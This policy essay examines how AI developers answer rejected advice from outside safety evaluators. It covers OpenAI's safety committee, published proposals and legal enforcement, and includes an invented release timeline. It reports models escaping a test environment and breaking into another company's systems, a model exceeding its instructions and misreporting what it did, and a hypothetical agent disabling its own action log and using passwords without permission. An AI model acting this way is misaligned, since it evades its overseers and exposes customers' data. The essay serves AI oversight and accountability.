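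OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than any outside evaluator, because it can require safeguards or stop a release. It is part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had caused delays on many others. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

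Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, called this testimony encouraging. It is the clearest public evidence that anyone overseeing OpenAI has held up a release. But the request came from a body that could order a delay, so the lack of resistance doesn't show how OpenAI would treat the same request from METR or Apollo, evaluators that can only advise.

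The testimony also left out which models the delays affected, how long they lasted, what worried the committee and what OpenAI changed, so outsiders can't learn from them. The two delays would matter much more if the committee had found a dangerous weakness that everyone else had missed than if it was waiting for a missing document. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain, in the annual report that the company owes the public, when and how the committee used its powers.

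The campaign also doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI closely. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second such director within a year of its restructuring in October 2025, but had not done so by September 2026.

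An incident that summer showed why it matters what the committee is told. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company followed that advice, which was bad. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs, so outsiders can't tell whether its members had a chance to disagree.

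OpenAI has shown that it can explain a decision to hold back a model. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. A similar two-sentence explanation of each of the committee's delays would give the public more information than Kolter's testimony did, and would be unlikely to help an attacker.

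## Which practices would work for AI release decisions

Governments developed most of the practices for answering rejected advice. A company deciding whether to release an AI model faces different conditions, and six of the differences affect which of these practices would work.

- The company chooses its evaluators and often pays them. Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, which it named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. It can also turn reviewers away. That month it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.
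- Reviews take days or weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.
- The product changes during the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of "configuration drift", in which a new tool or a looser filter alters the risk although the model itself stays the same.
- Some findings are dangerous or commercially secret. The facts a company most wants to protect can also be the ones that show how risky a model is, according to a source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).
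- Staff use the model for weeks or months before the public does.
- No statute makes a developer send its evaluator a reply.

### How each practice transfers

No developer has publicly used all seven practices together, so these verdicts are inferences from how each one worked elsewhere.

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Advice kept unaltered | With changes | The file must also identify the version and settings that the evaluator tested |
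| Written reasons | As it stands | The company needs nobody's permission, and the reply takes a page or two |
| Response deadline | With changes | The reply must come before the release, not a fixed number of days after the advice |
| Dissent record | With changes | The process must take days, and outside experts need a contract that lets them speak |
| Board minutes | As they stand | Courts already expect boards to record how they oversee serious risks |
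| Publication | Fails without law in the hardest cases | The company decides what is secret |
| Tracking | With changes | Advice must carry over when a new model replaces the old one |

Keeping the advice unaltered is easy, but a report on "the model" is ambiguous when the company has a dozen variants. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "portfolio blindness", where an audit correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal tool. The evaluator should therefore say which systems its advice doesn't cover, and list the filters, tools and permissions it tested. If the company changes any of these before release, it should tell the evaluator and add a note to the file.

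For a public launch, it is easy to set a deadline for replying to the evaluator. A deadline for internal use is harder to set, because a model may spread from one team to the next without a launch date. A company could require a reply before staff outside the research team get access, or before the model works unattended on internal systems. Either cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but without one the company could use a model for months before finishing its reply.

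The nuclear regulator's old dissent procedure had a ten-month timetable, which is longer than many models last. A developer could keep the useful parts (a signed objection, an agreed summary and a reader from another team) and finish in three days. It can't as easily copy the legal protection against reprisals that government staff have.

Voluntary publication works for advice the company can tolerate being made public. It works least well when the evidence is both alarming and valuable to rivals, as with METR's November assessment, because the company that disclosure would harm also decides what to redact.

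A developer that tracks recommendations by model can truthfully close one when it retires the model, even if the new model has the same fault. The tracker should follow the fault across models instead, and only the evaluator should be able to mark it as fixed.

### What published proposals recommend

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for handling rejected advice. Evaluators would work inside AI companies continuously and publish a report at least every quarter, listing any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company would publish its own report in response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for declining the others. A named senior employee would be accountable for this response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, if that failed,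 eventually to a government agency.

This would be a large improvement. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours, but Charnock and colleagues found no sign in METR's report of a formal process for what would happen if Anthropic refused. Their plan also has gaps. They ask for reasons for declining "any" recommendation in one place but only "key" ones in another, which would let the company decide which were key. They don't define which concerns are serious enough to escalate. Because they focus on internal use, they don't require the company to answer before a public release.

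*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as an argument over several rounds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because that would take exceptional stealth and some awareness of its situation. Part of the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm.

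The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found one in a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone needing to hide anything. They then wrote three "counter-cases", which are full arguments against relying on the safety case. To answer a counter-case, a developer has to say which step is wrong, not just that it has considered the feedback.

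Barrett and colleagues also recommend that a developer assess, communicate and explicitly accept any doubts that remain. DeepMind had listed several weaknesses in its safety case but did not estimate the resulting risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers also wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would make it invalid. They gave DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft, but their review covered only one round. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release.

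Cotra doubts that there is much to audit yet. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. The proposals differ on who judges a disagreement. Under Charnock and colleagues' plan, the company explains itself to its overseers and the public, while Cotra wants outside scientists to have enough evidence to judge for themselves. Her approach seems better for disputes about facts, but it would do less for disputes about how much risk to accept.

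*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites outside assessors' lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers as an advantage. An embedded evaluator has a contract by definition, so to protect independence Charnock and colleagues ask only for a ban on significant commercial ties and on payments that depend on the findings.

### A release with ten recommendations

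The invented AI company's next product is an agent, a model that carries out long computing jobs for business customers. The evaluator from May also tests it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 August | The evaluator gets the agent before staff outside the research team do. The company writes down which results would delay the release. |
| 24 August | The evaluator reports on the agreed day, with ten recommendations. Two are critical, meaning that the company should not release until it has followed them or its chief executive has accepted the risk in writing. |
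| 31 August | The company sends draft answers to all ten, with an updated agent. |
| 4 September | The evaluator replies to the draft and reports its new tests. |
| 9 September | The chief executive signs the final reasons. |
| 11 September | The board reviews the one critical recommendation that the company is rejecting, and allows the release. |
| 15 September | The company releases the agent. It and the evaluator publish their documents. |

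The first critical recommendation followed from 4 test jobs out of 200 in which the agent switched off the log of its own actions. The evaluator wanted the log kept where the agent couldn't reach it. The company moved it, and the evaluator found no failures in another 200 jobs. (The true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since $1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$.)

The other critical recommendation concerned passwords. In 3 of the 200 jobs, the agent came across a password and used it without permission. The evaluator advised limiting unattended work to one hour until it had tested a fix. The company refused, and its completed form follows.

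| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | "Limit unattended work to one hour until we have tested a fix." Evaluator, 24 August, critical. |
| Answer | Rejected. The limit will be eight hours. |
| What we accept | The agent used a password without permission in 3 of 200 jobs. |
| Our safeguard | The agent can now use only passwords on a list. In 400 jobs of our own, it got round the list once. The evaluator has not tested this, and notes that the true rate could be 1.2%. |
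| Where we disagree | On the facts. We think 1 such case in 100 would lose or expose data. The evaluator thinks 1 in 10. Neither of us has good evidence. |
| Risk accepted | We expect 100,000 jobs in the first month, so about 250 cases. By our estimate 2 or 3 would do harm, and by the evaluator's 25. Customers, and people whose data they hold, would bear it. |
| Why we accept it | Customers want to run jobs overnight. A one-hour limit would cost us about $8 million in sales by December. |
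| What reopens this | Eight confirmed harmful cases in any 30 days. The one-hour limit then returns within a day, and the board meets within a week. |
| Dissent | Attached, from the engineer who built the list. |
| Signed | Chief executive, 9 September |

The company adopted six of the remaining eight recommendations in full and one in part, and put off the last until 30 November. The public version has to list the recommendations one by one, because otherwise the company could truthfully announce that it had adopted eight of ten "in full or in part" without saying which.

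The reopening clause sets its trigger at eight cases because that number distinguishes between the two forecasts. If the company's forecast of 2 or 3 harmful cases a month is right, the chance of seeing eight or more is below 1%. If the evaluator's forecast of 25 is right, eight or more is almost certain, and still about 93% likely if customers report only half of the cases. A trigger of 50 would have looked just as responsible on paper, but it would probably never have been reached under either forecast.

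The company, the board and the evaluator each hold the confidential file, so nobody can quietly change it. The public version is shorter.

| Subject | Confidential file | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | The test jobs, and where the agent found the passwords | The failure rates |
| Safeguard | How the list works, and how the agent got round it | That the list exists, and failed once in 400 jobs |
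| Cost of the limit | Expected sales, customer by customer | The $8 million total |
| Dissent | The signed statement | The full text with the engineer's role, but no name |
| Reopening clause | In full | In full |

The evaluator adds its own redaction statement, confirming that readers can follow the dispute without the missing details.

On 7 October, 22 days after the release, the company confirms the eighth harmful case. Customers have run about as many jobs as it expected, so heavy use doesn't explain the number. The one-hour limit returns the next day, and the board meets on 13 October with the evaluator present. Either the agent is getting round the list more often than once in 400 jobs, or more than 1 case in 100 does harm. The evaluator had questioned both figures. The company should be able to tell which one was wrong from the log it moved on the evaluator's advice.

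### Delay, lawsuits, soft advice and misreading

This timetable puts 22 days between the advice and the release, which a company racing a rival would resent. Most of that time goes on fixing and retesting the agent, and filling in the form might take a day. A deeper review takes longer than the form. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round, and Charnock and colleagues report that the six-day investigation at OpenAI was meant to take two days. The best way to reduce delay is to use evaluators who already work inside the company, because they can start earlier and only have to learn its systems once.

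Requiring the company to answer overruled advice before release doesn't allow for emergencies. If the model on sale has a dangerous flaw that only the new one fixes, each day spent on replies does harm. With the consent of the board's chair, the company could release first and sign its reasons within two days. But the company would then decide what counts as an emergency, and it may come to treat a rival's launch as one.

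Lawyers will rightly object that anyone the agent harms could use the form as evidence. A sentence accepting two or three harmful cases a month proves that the chief executive knew of the danger. Charnock and colleagues add that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them with evaluators. They suggest that contracts require evaluators to warn the company of legal demands for these documents and to seek confidential treatment where they can.

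Keeping no record is also dangerous when shareholders sue, as Boeing's directors found. This argument for keeping records is much less convincing when an injured customer sues, and no contract can fix that, though legislators could. US law already keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages suits so that investigators can write frankly. A similar rule for signed safety reasons would encourage candour but deprive victims of useful evidence. A narrower rule, protecting only the estimates and not the underlying test results, might be a fair compromise.

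Evaluators may also soften their advice to keep their access. The form could make this worse, since grading a recommendation "critical" rather than "important" now causes trouble for the client. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators, making them wait before they take a job with a developer, and having colleagues who don't work at the company check the findings, all of which would help. But Reuters reported that companies and evaluators had discussed barring staff embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but could leave an evaluator more dependent on a single client.

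A company could promise not to end an evaluator's contract within a year of a critical finding, but it could still decline to renew it afterwards. Readers could not detect this problem from the published record, because a fall in critical findings might mean safer models or more timid evaluators. This objection has no full answer while developers choose their own evaluators.

The last worry is that journalists and the public will treat every refusal as a scandal. Experts and decision-makers often disagree, and one large study found that the FDA went against about a fifth of its committees' votes. A headline writer could pick either the low risk or the warning threshold from METR's November review of Anthropic. Publishing all ten answers together, with grades, gives readers some sense of proportion.

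The first company to publish its refusals of expert advice would look less safe than rivals that publish nothing, and it can't solve that problem alone. But if published refusals become routine, readers may pay no more attention to an alarming one than to the rest.

### Who could enforce a reply

A company can easily write a duty to reply into its own safety policy, and just as easily remove it. Anthropic's early policies implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that language. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that the new arrangements still rely largely on the company's own reporting. A duty to reply would probably be easier to keep than a promise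 to pause, because it demands far less of a company.

Policies often don't commit a company to replying to expert advice, so it can ask for input and then ignore it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on outside replication because the developer said it would "solicit input from external experts" but did not commit to letting anyone reproduce or audit its results.

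A promise to answer evaluators would have some legal force if a company put it in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The same promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might have no legal force, because Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Illinois' SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the law. That auditor could be well placed to check whether a company had replied to evaluators, if the law came to require replies.

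A contract could give the company a strong reason to answer critical recommendations without the evaluator having to sue its own client. It might say that if the company releases a model without answering such a recommendation, the evaluator may publish it the same day, minus any dangerous details. Evaluators may find it hard to get companies to agree to this clause. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports by new evaluation firms while they learn how its models work, according to Stan. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports.

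Unlike evaluators, a board or trust can hold a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are the obvious places to send a critical recommendation that the company has rejected, and OpenAI's committee has asked for delays before. Sending it to such a body is the best option available now, but it depends on part-time overseers getting the evaluator's report directly and being willing to oppose the executives they work with.

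Securities law will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. If a company rejected its evaluators' most serious concern and then told investors it had addressed the evaluators' concerns, investors could sue it for misleading them. But the law protects investors from false statements and doesn't generally require a company to answer safety advice, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to say less.

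Only a regulator could bind every developer at once, which would also remove the disadvantage of being the first to publish refusals. The United States has mostly moved in the other direction. The Next Web reported that a planned mandatory 90-day government review of new models became a voluntary 30-day one. The Information reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. However, nobody can compel those companies to answer the advice.

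The main alternative in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives the bill's full title, which includes the words "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". Nolan (2026) reported that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Critics of federal oversight, such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, fear it would amount to a licensing system.

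A duty to reply wouldn't need a licensing system. Congress could adapt the rule that makes the Transportation Secretary answer the NTSB, and require the answer before release. The regulator would check for a signed answer to each critical recommendation, without deciding who was right. It could also read the confidential version, so that at least one reader the company had not chosen would see the evaluator's evidence.
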